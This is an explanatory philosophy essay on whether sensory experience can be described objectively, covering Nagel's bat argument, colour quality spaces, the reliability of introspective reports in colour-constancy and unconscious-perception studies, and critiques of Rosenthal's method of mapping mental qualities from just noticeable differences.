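# Describing Sensory Experience Objectively When Introspective Reports Cannot Be Trusted

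## What would it take to describe an experience one cannot have?

To the person having the experience, seeing a ripe tomato is nothing like hearing a high note on a violin. Philosophers use the term "phenomenal quality" for an aspect of what an experience is like, such as the look of red or the sound of the high note. People find these qualities very hard to describe. A sighted person asked what red looks like will mention tomatoes and blood, which helps only someone who has seen them.

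Philosophers and psychologists have looked for descriptions of sensory experience that would inform someone who has never had the experience, and for evidence more reliable than the reports of people who have. Both tasks are harder with animals, because animals cannot report their experiences in words and some have senses that humans lack.

A sensory modality is a single sense, such as vision, hearing or smell. An introspective report is a statement that a subject makes about her own experience, as when a patient tells the dentist that her ache has gone from sharp to dull. By contrast, a statement that a lamp is brighter than a window is about the lamp and the window, so anyone with a light meter can check it. The perceptual role of an experience's qualities is the part they play in detecting things and telling them apart. For example, shoppers can pick the ripe tomatoes out of a crate because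 ripe and unripe ones look different to them.

### The bat

*What is it like to be a bat?* (Nagel, 1974) gave the problem its best-known form. Nagel chose bats because few people doubt that they, as mammals, have experience, but their senses are different enough from ours to make that experience hard to describe. Most bats perceive by echolocation. They send out rapid, high-pitched cries, and their brains match the cries with the returning echoes to judge the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of things with a precision comparable to that of human sight. Nagel defines an organism as having conscious experience when there is something it is like to be that organism, so if bats have experience, there is something it is like to perceive an insect by sonar.

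Nagel thinks people cannot use imagination to learn what it is like for a bat to be a bat. A person can picture having webbed arms, catching insects in the mouth at dusk and hanging upside down in an attic all day, but at best this shows what it would be like for a human to behave as a bat does. He does not think that adding to human experience, subtracting from it or both would help, because people have only human material to imagine with. They can still form a "schematic conception" of bat experience, in which sonar is a kind of three-dimensional forward perception and bats feel some version of pain, fear and hunger. But they cannot conceive of the specific character of those experiences.

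Nagel argues that this specific character can exist even if nobody can conceive of it. Intelligent bats or Martians who studied humans might be just as unable to conceive of human experience. If they concluded that there is nothing precise that it is like to be human, they would be wrong, and humans know that they would be wrong. The same gap can exist within one species. Nagel says that he has no access to the experience of a person deaf and blind from birth, and that such a person presumably has no access to his.

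Nagel argues that the difficulty arises because facts about experience are tied to a point of view. A point of view, in his sense, is a type that many individuals can share, so he is not claiming that experience is private. One person can know and say what another's experience is like if the two are similar enough, but the less similar they are, the less success they can expect.

A Martian without vision could learn what lightning is, because lightning exists outside the mind and can be detected by means other than sight. Physicists understand it better as they rely less on how it looks to humans. But when the thing to be explained is how lightning looks, each step away from the human point of view seems to lead away from it. Nagel thought that nobody yet had any conception of how physicalism, the view that mental states are states of the body, could be true, though he did not infer that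 it is false.

(One of his notes loosens the argument a little. Some blind people detect nearby objects by making clicks or tapping a cane, and Nagel grants that someone who knew what this was like might get a rough idea of the bat's much finer sonar. Whoever can take up a point of view roughly gets a rough conception. His claim was about what it takes even to form a conception of the bat's experience, which comes before any question of knowing whether the conception is correct.)

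Nagel closes the article, which is known for its pessimism, by proposing new concepts and a new method, "an objective phenomenology not dependent on empathy or the imagination". Phenomenology here means a systematic description of what experiences are like, and Nagel wants one that would make sense, at least in part, to beings who could never have those experiences. Describing bat sonar would require it, but one could begin with humans by trying to explain to a person blind from birth what it is like to see. He rejects comparisons across the senses, such as the one between red and the sound of a trumpet. He finds structural features of perception more promising, although he expects the description to leave something out and eventually reach a limit.

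Nagel still stands by the proposal. In a 2024 commentary, he objects that Carolyn Ristau, who had written on the bat researcher Donald Griffin, misreads him as saying that a bat's experience is wholly unknowable to humans. He says that what Griffin and others have since discovered about bats is precisely the kind of result he had in mind.

### A map of the colours

Colour best shows what a structural description might look like. In *Structuralism in the Science of Consciousness*, Lee and Fink name three dimensions along which colour experiences vary: hue, saturation and brightness. Red, yellow, green and blue differ in hue. A vivid red loses saturation as it fades towards grey, and a light colour is brighter than a dark one. Plotted on all three dimensions, the colours fill a solid in which similar ones lie close together. In an example from *Basic sensible qualities and the structure of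 appearance* (2008), crimson and magenta are more similar to each other than either is to chartreuse, so chartreuse lies further away.

A map of this kind is a quality space, which Clark (2000), in *A Theory of Sentience*, defines as an ordering in which relative distance represents relative similarity. Each quality of a sense has a place in the space, fixed by its relations to the others. The idea isn't limited to colour, and one can try to draw such a map for pitch, for odours, or for whatever a bat gets from an echo.

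Suppose someone explains the colour map to a woman blind from birth. She can learn that colours vary in three ways and that the hues form a circle, so that a path from red through yellow, green and blue leads back to red. She can also learn that orange lies between red and yellow. Removing the names of the colours would still leave the number of dimensions, the order of the points and the distances between them. These are structural facts, which describe how experiences are arranged without naming any particular quality. She can understand all of this without sight. Philosophers disagree about whether she would know anything about what red looks like.

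One way to build the map is to ask people how alike two colours seem to them and plot the answers. Another is to test which coloured samples they can tell apart, without asking about their experiences. A just noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest difference between two stimuli that a subject detects on a set share of trials. In *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, Rosenthal (2025) proposes building the whole space from JNDs.

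### Two meanings of "objective"

Defenders of either way of drawing the map all say they want an objective description, but they do not all want the same thing.

For Nagel, a fact is more objective if creatures with more varied points of view can understand it, and fully objective if a creature could understand it from any point of view. The philosopher Andrew Lee uses "objective" in the same sense and argues, in a paper that Rosenthal finds convincing, that purely structural facts about experience are objective.

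Rosenthal doubts that Nagel's distinction holds once points of view are allowed to be more or less similar. For his own purposes, he takes objectivity to be "maximum intersubjective reliability", meaning that different observers who check the same claim should, as nearly as possible, get the same result. He is concerned with how good the evidence for a description is, rather than with Nagel's question of what it takes to understand it.

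A description can pass Nagel's test and fail Rosenthal's, or the reverse. Suppose a man with migraines says that his headaches differ in exactly two respects, and that Monday's was twice as far from Tuesday's as from Wednesday's. Someone who has never had a headache can understand this claim, because it requires only the ideas of experience, number and distance, so it is objective in Nagel's sense. But it does badly by Rosenthal's standard, because nobody can put Monday's headache next to Tuesday's and measure the difference, and the man himself may say something different next week.

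Twenty people might sniff a jar with their eyes shut and all say, today and again in a month, that it seems to them just as it does when they smell cinnamon. Rosenthal counts sincere verbal report as typically a fully objective indicator of how things seem to a person, though he distrusts introspection as a measure of which quality a perceptual state has or how similar two such qualities are. But a person born without a sense of smell can learn that all twenty agree and still have no idea what cinnamon smells like. Only people who can smell have access to the quality the twenty agree about, so this description is subjective in Nagel's sense.

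The migraine example is artificial, but Rosenthal thinks much recent work on quality spaces has the same problem. Anyone can understand a space built from introspective judgements, but it may be wrong. He proposes testing responses to stimuli instead, because an experimenter can control exactly what she presents and present it again. He recognises that this may seem to have a serious drawback, since the procedure makes no reference to consciousness. It needs a further step to describe how things appear to the subject, and he thinks he can supply that step.

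### Three questions in one

"What is it like to be a bat?" combines at least three questions. The first is whether the bat has experiences at all. The second is how those experiences are arranged, if it has them, meaning in how many ways they vary and which are similar to which. The third is which phenomenal qualities fill that arrangement.

Answering one of these questions does not obviously answer the others. A complete map of everything a bat can tell apart by sonar would not by itself show that the bat has experiences, since, as Nagel points out, one could ascribe the same functional states to robots that behaved like people but experienced nothing. Rosenthal cites experiments in which people firmly deny having perceived a stimulus but still guess well above chance what it was. If people can tell things apart without consciousness, bats presumably can too.

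Knowing that bats are conscious doesn't help much either, because it leaves open whether their sonar experience varies in two ways or in ten.

The difference between how experiences are arranged and what they are like is harder to see, and philosophers usually illustrate it with a case they call inversion. Two people sort every paint chip the same way and use the same words for them, but one has the experience when looking at grass that the other has when looking at blood, and so on systematically through all the colours. If this is possible, two people's experiences can be arranged identically and still differ in what they are like. The problem is even plainer with bats. Their experiences of echoes might be arranged exactly as human colour experiences are, but we would not conclude from this alone that echoes look coloured to them.

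Much of the disagreement is about how much we can learn about the rest of an experience from its structure. Nagel expects a structural description to be informative but to miss the specific character of the experience. Ned Block is less hopeful. Asked what conscious qualities are, he borrows Louis Armstrong's reply about jazz, "If you gotta ask, you ain't never gonna get to know" (as quoted by Rosenthal).

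Clark (1993) argues that the methods of psychophysics, which measures how perception varies with the stimulus, and sensory physiology could in principle explain qualitative facts in non-qualitative terms. Later structuralists differ in how much of experience they take to be structure. Fleming and Shea (2024) describe a hypothesis that the relations within an experience make up part of what it is like. A stronger position, which Lee and Fink call ontic structuralism, is that consciousness is nothing but structure.

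Rosenthal starts from mental qualities, his term for the properties of perceptual states that let a perceiver tell one stimulus from another, whether or not the states are conscious. He then explains subjective appearance, the way a perceptual state seems to the one who has it, in terms of perceptual role. Something appears red to a person when it seems the way things do when that person sees something red.

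In *Sensory Qualities, Sensible Qualities, Sensational Qualities*, Byrne writes that redness is a quality tomatoes appear to have, and that experiences do not appear red. He thinks it far from evident that anyone is aware of some further quality belonging to the experience. If he is right, a person who looks inward to report on the red of her experience may only be describing the tomato.

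## How far can reports about one's own sensations be trusted?

Suppose an experimenter shows people a scene and asks both about the objects in it and about how those objects look. If people describe their sensations less accurately than they describe objects, their answers about how the objects look should be worse. Researchers have run roughly this comparison since the 1980s in studies of colour constancy, the tendency of a surface to keep its apparent colour when the light on it changes. For example, a sheet of white paper sends quite different light to the eye in lamplight and in daylight, but people take it for white in both.

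### Matching the paper and matching the hue

Rosenthal's evidence against introspective judgements of colour comes from Lawrence Arend and Adam Reeves (1986) and from Cornelissen and Brenner's *Simultaneous colour constancy revisited* (1995). According to Rosenthal, participants were slower and less accurate, and reported more difficulty, when matching colours as they appeared than when matching the objects.

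Arend and Reeves put two arrays of the same simulated coloured papers side by side on a screen. The simulated light on one array was yellower or bluer than on the other. The subject adjusted a patch in one array to match its counterpart in the other. For the "paper match", she tried to make the patch look as if it were cut from the same sheet as its counterpart. For the "hue match", she tried to give the two patches the same hue and saturation.

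Experimenters score such matches with a constancy index, 1 − *a*/*b*. Both distances are measured on a standard colour chart: *a* is the distance between the subject's setting and the correct setting for the same paper under the new light, and *b* is the distance between the two lights. A subject who allows completely for the change of light scores 1, and one who reproduces the light from the other patch scores 0.

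*Levels of color constancy from some experimental studies* (Foster, 2017) gives average scores for both experiments, for a replication reported in *Naming versus matching in color constancy* (Troost and de Weert, 1991), and for a later experiment by Bäuml (1999). Foster estimated some of the figures from published graphs.

| Experiment | Paper match | Hue match | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arend and Reeves | 0.52 | 0.20 | 3 |
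| Troost and de Weert | 0.81 | 0.46 | 14 |
| Cornelissen and Brenner | 0.37 | 0.18 | 5 |
| Bäuml | 0.79 | 0.23 | 8 (paper), 6 (hue) |

The instruction clearly affects the scores. A subject who matched the papers perfectly would score 1, and one who ignored the surroundings and matched the hue of the light perfectly would score 0. A score near 0 in the hue column is therefore accurate. Arend and Reeves's subjects missed these targets by 0.48 on the paper match and 0.20 on the hue match, and Cornelissen and Brenner's missed by 0.63 and 0.18. Bäuml's did about equally well at both, and only Troost and de Weert's did clearly worse on hue. These scores don't support the claim that people are less accurate about how colours look than about which papers match.

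They don't refute it either, because 0 may not be the correct score. The surroundings of a patch can change how it looks, so two patches that send identical light to the eye may really look different. A subject who reported that difference faithfully would score above 0. Determining how far above would require an independent measure of how the patch looked to her, and the experiments didn't include one.

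The index does not measure speed or difficulty, and a slow, difficult judgement can still be correct. Hue matching may well be harder than paper matching, because the subject has to disregard the neighbouring patches. In the paper match she can use them, since the relations between patches stay much the same when the light changes.

In his final report on the project, Arend (1989) treats the two tasks as measuring two things, the apparent colour of a surface and the apparent colour of the light coming from it, rather than describing the results as a failure of introspection. His experiments with grey patches make this reading plausible. Subjects matched the greys of the surfaces almost perfectly whatever the illumination, while their brightness matches rose and fell with the light. They could tell that the surface was the same and that more light was coming from it, much as someone looking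 at a white wall can see that half of it is in shadow.

Some evidence suggests that hue matches follow real changes in appearance. In the side-by-side displays, the eye never has time to adapt fully to either light. When Arend gave subjects three minutes to adapt to a single light and then asked them to set a patch to a pure red, green, yellow or blue, the hues shifted much more than in the side-by-side displays. Foster also lists an experiment by Kuriki and Uchikawa (1996) in which four subjects adapted to each light in turn. They scored 0.69 for paper matches and 0.56 for hue matches. When each eye had its own light, the scores were 0.77 for paper and 0.72 for hue. So most of the gap between paper and hue disappears once the eye has adapted. One would expect this if patches look more alike after adaptation and people report it. It would be a strange coincidence if introspection happened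 to improve at the same time.

A more ordinary explanation for the original gap is that the instructions change where people look. Someone who looks longer at the coloured surroundings adapts to them more, so the patch really does look different. Cornelissen and Brenner tested this by tracking eye movements, and found that the instructions did change how long subjects looked at the surroundings. But in two of the five subjects, the instructions affected the matches much more than expected from their eye movements, and they concluded that several viewing strategies could not explain the effect.

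*The nature of instructional effects in color constancy* reports a further comparison, with four groups of untrained subjects. One group was told to match "color", without further explanation, and another to match the light reaching the eye. The other two matched either the actual or the apparent reflectance of the surface, meaning the share of light it reflects at each wavelength. With simple displays, the first two groups showed low constancy, and the people in them differed little from one another. Their answers would probably have varied more if they could only guess at the colour of the light, though their agreement doesn't prove that they were right.

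So the colour-matching experiments are weaker evidence against introspection than Rosenthal suggests. They do show that "match the colours" can mean at least two things, and that subjects may interpret it either way if the experimenter doesn't say which she means.

### When people do better than they say they can

Rosenthal also cites a second group of experiments, in which people perform better than their reports suggest. In Diana Raffman's work (2011), participants judged very slightly different colours to be identical, but when they had to match the colours, their settings reflected the difference. Rosenthal concludes that the participants' conscious mental qualities differed in ways they were not aware of.

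People may say "identical" for anything close enough. A subject could say "same" on a hundred trials in a row and still set her matches slightly to one side, and the experimenter could detect the small difference only from the settings. This would be a mild failure of report, because her answer would be too coarse for the question.

In *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images*, Beauny, de Heering and colleagues (2020) flashed photographs of natural and urban scenes for microseconds, so briefly that they did not need a second image to interrupt the viewer's processing. Participants first said whether they had seen nothing, detected something or identified it. According to Rosenthal, the experimenters used these answers to find a duration at which people could consciously detect a scene but not identify it, and people who then had to choose an answer scored well above chance.

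A sceptic can reply that "I couldn't identify it" is ambiguous. The participant may have had no impression of what the scene was, or a faint one that she didn't trust. Psychologists call this the criterion problem. A cautious person needs more evidence before she says "seen", so she will deny seeing things she was faintly conscious of.

Amerio, Michel and colleagues (2024) designed the experiments in *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets* to get around this problem. A vernier stimulus is a pair of vertical lines, one above the other, and the "offset" is a sideways shift between them. On every trial, the twelve participants saw two such pairs in succession. One pair was offset to the left or right by a twentieth of a degree of visual angle, and the other was aligned. Participants gave a direction for both pairs, including the aligned one, and then said in which pair the offset had been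 more visible. They had to choose one, so caution could not lower their visibility scores. If someone gets the direction right more often than chance but picks the offset pair as more visible no more often than chance, she has presumably used information that she was not aware of.

Each participant completed about 1,900 trials. In some, the lines appeared for one to three thousandths of a second, and in others a pattern of further lines followed, making the first ones harder to see. Amerio and colleagues found some signs of perception without awareness but "no conclusive evidence thereof". They also simulated observers who differed in how much of their sensory evidence they could use when judging visibility. The simulated observers that best fitted the data had slightly less than full access to that evidence. Rosenthal cites this paper as reporting findings similar to those of Beauny and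 colleagues, which makes the results sound firmer than Amerio and colleagues do.

If we accept these results, people's errors are mostly omissions. They call two colours the same when some part of them has registered a difference, or they say they can't identify a scene they know something about. This makes "those look the same to me" poor evidence that a person's perceptual states are the same. The results cast much less doubt on "those look different to me", at least when the person says it reliably about one pair of stimuli and not about another. A researcher who relied only on the differences people report would probably count too few mental qualities, but the ones she counted could still be real.

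### What could check an introspective report?

Rosenthal argues that checking the accuracy of introspective reports, like checking a thermometer, requires another way to measure the same thing. We can learn about mental qualities only through subjective reports and through their perceptual role, so checking the reports depends on testing which stimuli people can tell apart. He adds that one can't avoid this by assuming that the same stimulus always produces the same mental quality, because nobody knows that it does.

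Discrimination tests can expose some false reports. Most people would stop believing a man who insists that red and green apples look vividly different to him if he couldn't sort them in light dim enough to hide every other clue but bright enough for everyone else to sort them.

This kind of check doesn't work for every report. The man with migraines was comparing headaches that nobody can put side by side. Even an experimenter who can repeat a stimulus exactly can't assume, by Rosenthal's own argument, that he has repeated the experience.

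A second gap comes from how Rosenthal proposes to use just noticeable differences. Testing for them is supposed to reveal every quality a person can experience. He grants that a stimulus sometimes produces a quality that does not correspond to it. For example, a grey picture of a banana tends to look yellowish because people know that bananas are yellow. He reasonably sets such cases aside, because he wants to know which qualities are available to a person, not which one will occur in a given situation. But checking someone's report that the banana looked yellow requires knowing which quality occurred, and a complete list of the shades that person can experience doesn't provide that information.

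One could find out by asking her to adjust a plain patch until it matched the banana. Her adjustment is a response to stimuli, so Rosenthal could count it as evidence from perceptual role. That would make his claim much more plausible, but the check would then include matching, adjusting, sorting and whatever else people do with the things they perceive, rather than JNDs alone.

Paßler and Doerig (2024) give a reason to doubt that brain measurements are independent of reports and other behaviour in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*. To decide whether a pattern of brain activity mirrors a person's colour experiences, researchers need a description of those experiences to compare it with, and they get that description from behaviour, including reports. They therefore can't use scans to reject all reports from the start, but they might later use scans to correct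 some of them. People first judged thermometers partly by whether they agreed with the feeling of hot and cold, and now use them to correct that feeling. Similarly, a brain measure that agreed with reports and discrimination in thousands of easy cases would deserve some weight in a hard one.

Experimenters can also check reports against each other. They can repeat a question in different words, include trials where nothing has changed, or predict how a patch should look after three minutes of yellow light and see whether people who don't know the prediction report seeing it that way. All these checks depend on behaviour, but they can still catch careless or confused subjects, and most scientific instruments were first tested with checks no better than these. Rosenthal is right that introspection cannot be used to establish its own reliability, but that doesn't mean JNDs are the only way to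 test it.

### Wrong about the state, or wrong about how it seems

Rosenthal thinks that introspection is reliable about some things. A woman might look at two paint chips and say that they give her exactly the same colour experience, although her matches show that she registers a difference between them. On his view, she is mistaken about her mental states, because they have different mental qualities, but she is not mistaken that they seemed the same to her.

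He thinks that only the first kind of mistake is possible. The subjective appearances, he argues, make up a person's introspective awareness. They are not some further object that she might inspect badly. This is why he trusts sincere reports of how things seem, although he allows that psychological noise occasionally distorts one and that researchers have ways of filtering it out. (He finds further support for the distinction in people who miss a change in a picture and report that they still see the old version.)

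This distinction causes a problem for his own use of the colour-matching experiments. If a hue match expresses how the patches seem to the subject, then on his view she can hardly be wrong, and "less accurate" is the wrong description. If it expresses her judgement about which mental qualities she has, she can be wrong, but showing this would require knowing which qualities she has, and the experimenters knew only what light they had put on the screen.

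Even if nobody can be wrong about how things seem to them, their reports can still be mistaken. Rosenthal says that people describe an experience by comparing it with cases of perceiving, as when someone says that a colour looks closer to the yellow of a lemon than to that of a canary. That person has to remember how lemons and canaries look, and she can misremember. A report useful to anyone else almost always contains a comparison like this.

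The criterion problem raises a more basic disagreement about whether caution changes only a subject's reports or also her experience. If a subject earns a dollar for every flash she correctly reports and loses ten dollars for every false alarm, she will report fewer flashes. Most people would probably say that the fines changed her answers but not her experience. Rosenthal says that whatever makes her more cautious also makes fewer of her perceptions conscious, because he defines a perception as conscious only if she takes herself to be perceiving. His conclusion follows from that definition, but someone who thinks a faint experience can occur without the subject being willing to report it will reject the definition and regard her cautious "no" as a false report about how things seemed.

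### Discounting a report without throwing it away

Introspective claims that deserve very little trust are easy to find. Paßler and Doerig describe the odour research of Hans Henning, who proposed in 1916 that all smells were related to six primary ones. He took the six from descriptions that he and two collaborators produced on a walk through a botanical garden. He then had participants arrange unlabelled odours in order of similarity, interpreted the results with the six already in mind, and arrived at a prism with a primary odour at each corner. In 1927 Dimmick objected that Henning had no sound statistical support for the six. Researchers still disagree about how many primary odours there are, or how many dimensions smells vary in.

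Paßler and Doerig do not conclude that researchers should stop asking people how things smell. Later investigators asked narrower questions of more people. They had subjects rate pairs of odours instead of giving general descriptions, and used statistics that allow for differences between individuals and for the effect of context. Paßler and Doerig think that anyone who wants to describe experience needs some such reports. They assume that reports match experience reasonably well under normal conditions, but not, for example, when a subject is under pressure to answer in a certain way.

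The best reply to the general charge that introspection is unreliable is that "introspection" covers reports of very different quality. Someone who says how many basic smells there are is proposing a theory, while someone who says which of two smells in front of them is more like a third is doing a small task that an experimenter can repeat the next day.

Even when questions are narrow, people may learn from the experimenter what sort of answer she expects. *Human color constancy in cast shadows* reports a moderate degree of constancy among mostly untrained observers who were given explicit instructions for adjusting colours. In a follow-up, the researchers dropped the practice trials and sent the observers out of the room while the light was being changed, and the constancy scores fell almost to zero. The researchers had changed two things at once and could not say which was responsible,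 but either way, a procedure that makes subjects agree may have done so by coaching them.

Rosenthal's suspicion of introspection therefore justifies treating reports as noisy evidence, with different error margins for different kinds of report. It is a good reason to prefer discrimination tests where they can answer the question, but not to ignore reports where they can't. Rosenthal points out that an experimenter can measure just noticeable differences (JNDs) even for pain, by varying the heat or pressure that causes it. A neurologist has nothing similar to vary for the man with migraines, and if she refused to listen to him because nobody could check what he said, she would have no evidence about what his headaches are like.

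## How is a quality space built from discrimination alone?

In Rosenthal's method, an experimenter can map the colours a man sees without asking him what they are like. She starts with one coloured light, changes it very slightly, perhaps making it a little redder, and tests many times whether he can tell the two lights apart. She adjusts the size of the change until he detects it on a preset share of trials. The two lights are then one just noticeable difference (JND) apart. Rosenthal mentions a share of 50% and says that some experimenters set it higher.

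The subject doesn't have to describe the two stimuli, or even be aware of the difference. If he guesses correctly often enough, he has discriminated between them. Experimenters can also test animals by training them to respond differently to the two stimuli.

She then starts from the new light, finds the light one JND beyond it, and keeps going. Eventually she reaches a light the man can't see, which marks the edge of the space. She then returns to the first light and varies it in other ways, making it paler or brighter. When she has run out of new directions, she has a map of every light he can tell apart, with neighbours one JND from each other. Rosenthal then infers a mental quality for each place on the map and arranges these qualities in the same way as the lights.

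The map describes one person at one time, because people differ in what they can tell apart and each person's ability varies with circumstances. Rosenthal therefore expects their mental qualities to vary slightly too. He also says that nobody would build a space this way, because it would take far too long. He intends the procedure to explain what makes a mental quality the one it is, namely that it lets a person tell a particular stimulus from its barely distinguishable neighbours.

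### Six stimuli in a ring

Suppose a creature can perceive six stimuli, which an experimenter numbers 1 to 6 in order of wavelength. She counts two stimuli as one just noticeable difference (JND) apart if the creature can tell them apart on 75% of trials. The creature tells stimuli with neighboring numbers apart on about 75% of trials, and does equally well with 6 and 1. It tells the other nine pairs apart nearly every time.

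Starting from 1, she finds that its neighbours are 2 and 6. The other neighbour of 2 is 3, and so on up to 6, whose neighbours are 5 and 1. The six stimuli therefore form a ring, although she numbered them along a line. Human hues also form a circle, even though wavelengths run in a line from short to long.

She can now measure the distance between any two stimuli by counting the fewest steps from one to the other:

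| Steps | Pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6, 6–1 |
| 2 | 1–3, 2–4, 3–5, 4–6, 5–1, 6–2 |
| 3 | 1–4, 2–5, 3–6 |

Stimulus 5 is only two steps from 1, by way of 6. The percentages for distant pairs wouldn't have told her this, since the creature tells 1 from 3 and 1 from 4 almost perfectly. Every distance longer than one step comes from adding up short ones. (Whether the number of steps also measures how similar two experiences are is a separate question.)

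The number of dimensions depends on which stimuli she tests. Suppose she finds a seventh that is one JND from each of the other six, as a grey might be from six very pale colours. Stimuli 1 and 4 are now only two steps apart, through the seventh. The seventh belongs at the centre of the ring, so the space needs a second dimension. Young, Keller and Rosenthal (2014), in *Quality-space theory in olfaction*, describe dimensions as emerging in this way. The experimenter adds a dimension whenever the JNDs no longer fit into those she has, rather than fixing the number in advance.

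### From stimuli to mental qualities

Rosenthal's inference from stimuli to the mind depends on the premise that a subject can tell two stimuli apart only if they produce different mental qualities in her. Young and colleagues defend the inference as the best explanation of her ability to tell them apart. If two stimuli put her in the same state, she would have no basis for responding to them differently, so when she does, her states must differ. In conscious perception the states differ in quality, and Young and colleagues think it arbitrary to call the difference something else when the perception is unconscious.

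A critic could say that unconscious discrimination relies on processing in the nervous system that isn't mental. Rosenthal replies that such processing could then explain conscious discrimination just as well, which would leave mental qualities with no role in explaining it. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks that conscious qualities guide behaviour, but it doesn't show that every internal difference is a mental quality. A supermarket scanner tells two barcodes apart by going into different states, and few people would credit it with mental qualities. The premise establishes a difference inside the perceiver, but it takes a further argument to show that a role in telling things apart is enough to make that difference a sensory quality.

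Rosenthal's procedure can also overestimate the number of mental qualities. Suppose a creature has only two brightness qualities, dim and bright, and its senses are noisy. Light A always looks dim to it, light C always looks bright, and light B looks dim half the time and bright half the time. The experimenter shows it two lights at a time and rewards it for picking the brighter one. With A and B, it picks correctly whenever B looks bright and has to guess when both look dim, so it is right on 75% of trials. It does equally well with B and C, and never confuses A with C. Rosenthal's procedure would put the three lights on a line, one JND apart, and infer three mental qualities, although the creature has only two.

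The premise still holds in this case, because whenever the creature isn't guessing, the two lights have produced different qualities. But it doesn't follow that each light has a quality of its own. Rosenthal says that mental qualities are "determined statistically and may overlap", so he might answer that B's quality is the even mixture of dim and bright. However, that mixture describes how B looks over many trials, and on any single trial the creature is in only one of its two states.

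### Is there really a smallest noticeable difference?

In *A Shared Intuitive (Mis)understanding of Psychophysical Law*, Sanford and Halberda (2023) argue that people can detect differences smaller than the "just noticeable difference", despite its name. They found that psychology students and members of the public both tend to believe otherwise. Their argument relies on signal detection theory, which holds that the sensation produced by the same stimulus varies in strength from trial to trial. A slightly heavier bag will therefore feel heavier slightly more often than not. With enough trials, an experimenter should be able to detect this advantage even for very small differences, as long as they affect the nerves at all.

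*Successful Discrimination of Tiny Numerical Differences* (2023) reports an experiment in which more than 400 adults glanced at two groups of dots and chose the one with more dots. Earlier researchers had put the limit for such judgements at around 8 dots against 9. The participants scored above chance on every comparison, including 50 dots against 51, where they were right 51.3% of the time. A study with few participants would probably have missed such a small advantage over guessing.

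Rosenthal cites Sanford and Halberda and replies that his procedure assumes nothing about the physical size of a JND. He says all that matters is that a person reliably indicates that two stimuli differ, and would find them indistinguishable if they were any closer. But Sanford and Halberda object to the second condition. If the experimenter moves two stimuli slightly closer together, the score might fall from 75% to 74%, so the stimuli don't suddenly become indistinguishable below 75%.

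He could drop the second half and treat a JND as whatever difference yields a chosen score. Most experimenters already use the term this way, as Sanford and Halberda point out. But the number of places on the map would then depend on which score the experimenter chose. If sensations vary along a bell curve of the same width for both stimuli, as is usually assumed, a difference that yields 75% correct is about twenty times as large as one that yields 51.3%. If the experimenter lowered her criterion to 51.3% and could fill in the gaps between her six stimuli, she would find about 120 places instead of six. In a three-dimensional space, the number would grow several thousandfold.

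The 120 places would still form a ring. A quality space built from just-noticeable differences can therefore be good evidence of how many ways a creature's discriminations vary and which places are next to each other, but it doesn't show how many mental qualities the creature has. This makes it hard to accept Rosenthal's claim that the finished map lists every quality a person can have.

### When neighbours don't behave

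Nelson Goodman argued that one sample can be just noticeably different from another without the reverse being true. Suppose a dark grey looks the same as a middle grey, and a light grey looks different from both. The light grey is just noticeably different from the dark one because it is the first lighter shade that looks different from it. But the first darker shade that looks different from the light grey is the middle one, not the dark one, so the reverse does not hold.

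Rosenthal replies that such irregularities occur in any very fine measurement and that scientists have standard ways of adjusting for them. Those adjustments work for irregularities caused by noise, but this one comes from how the experimenter looks for the next step, so more trials won't remove it. A better remedy, already used for the ring, is to call two stimuli neighbours when the subject tells them apart at the chosen rate, whichever she started from.

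Failures of transitivity cause more trouble. A person may be unable to tell the first of three greys from the second, or the second from the third, yet still tell the first from the third. If stimuli he can't tell apart always produced the same mental quality, all three greys would produce the same one. But he can tell the first from the third, so by Rosenthal's premise they produce different qualities. Failing to tell two stimuli apart therefore doesn't prove that they produce the same quality.

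Rosenthal deals with this by borrowing an idea from Lee's *Modeling Mental Qualities*, which represents each quality by a region of the space instead of a point. Lee's own reason for using regions is that experiences differ in precision. An apple in the centre of a person's view may look crimson, but at the edge it may look red without looking any particular shade of red. No single point in the space would be right for the second experience, so Lee gives it a larger region that includes many shades.

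Regions can overlap, and Lee uses this to explain the greys. He measures overlap as the size of the shared part divided by the average size of the two regions, so it runs from 0 for separate regions to 1 for identical ones. The chance that someone will match A with B and B with C but not A with C then goes with

overlap(A, B) × overlap(B, C) × (1 − overlap(A, C)).

Suppose the three greys occupy stretches of a line from 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 2 to 4. Each grey shares half its stretch with the next, and the first and last share nothing, so the formula gives ½ × ½ × 1, or 0.25. If all three occupied the same stretch, it would give 0. Lee accepts that the real relationship may not be this simple, in which case the formula would only rank cases as more or less likely.

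He also suggests how to measure the regions. To find their size, an experimenter can repeat the JND tests further and further from the centre of a participant's gaze, where the participant needs larger differences to tell stimuli apart and so presumably has less precise experiences. To find the shape of one region, the experimenter can ask the participant to compare a colour chip at the edge of their view with chips at the centre. The central chips that the participant sometimes takes to be the same colour as the one at the edge belong to that region. If these chips vary a lot in brightness but hardly at all in hue, the participant's experience is more precise about hue than about brightness.

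This depends on separating precision from noise. Lee imagines a woman, Aya, whose experiences of a scarlet chip are always precise but change at random, so that it looks scarlet, then crimson, then vermilion. He also imagines a man, Beto, to whom the chip always looks the same, but only vaguely red. Both would be bad at telling similar chips apart. An experimenter might distinguish Aya from Beto by showing them two identical chips, since Aya would often see a difference and Beto never would. But if Aya had learned to ignore small differences, her answers could look much like his. Ordinary people may be both noisy and imprecise, so an experimenter can't tell from a large JND how much of it is due to noise and how much to imprecision.

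Lee also concludes that a map of mental qualities can't simply copy a map of perceptible colours. An experience can be imprecise about which shade a surface has, but he argues that surface colours themselves are neither precise nor imprecise. Rosenthal groups physically different stimuli that a person can't tell apart into regions on the map of stimuli, and he carries these regions over to the map of mental qualities.

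Metamers, which are physically different stimuli that look the same, such as two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths, are much easier to handle. The map records what the subject can tell apart, so metamers go in the same place. Researchers who study human vision can save a lot of work by describing each light by its effect on the three types of cone in the eye. With an animal whose receptors nobody has studied, they would have to find its metamers by testing.

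### Telling one sense from another

Rosenthal counts two stimuli as belonging to the same sensory modality if an experimenter can gradually change one until it is just noticeably different from the other, and then indistinguishable from it. She can make an orange light redder in small steps until it matches a red one, but she can't do the same with an orange light and a high note. The test doesn't refer to what the experiences are like, and Young and colleagues suggest that it would also work for unusual senses such as echolocation.

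Young and colleagues assign heat and capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies hot, to two senses because nobody can gradually turn capsaicin into heat. Both activate the same receptor, though, which might suggest a single sense.

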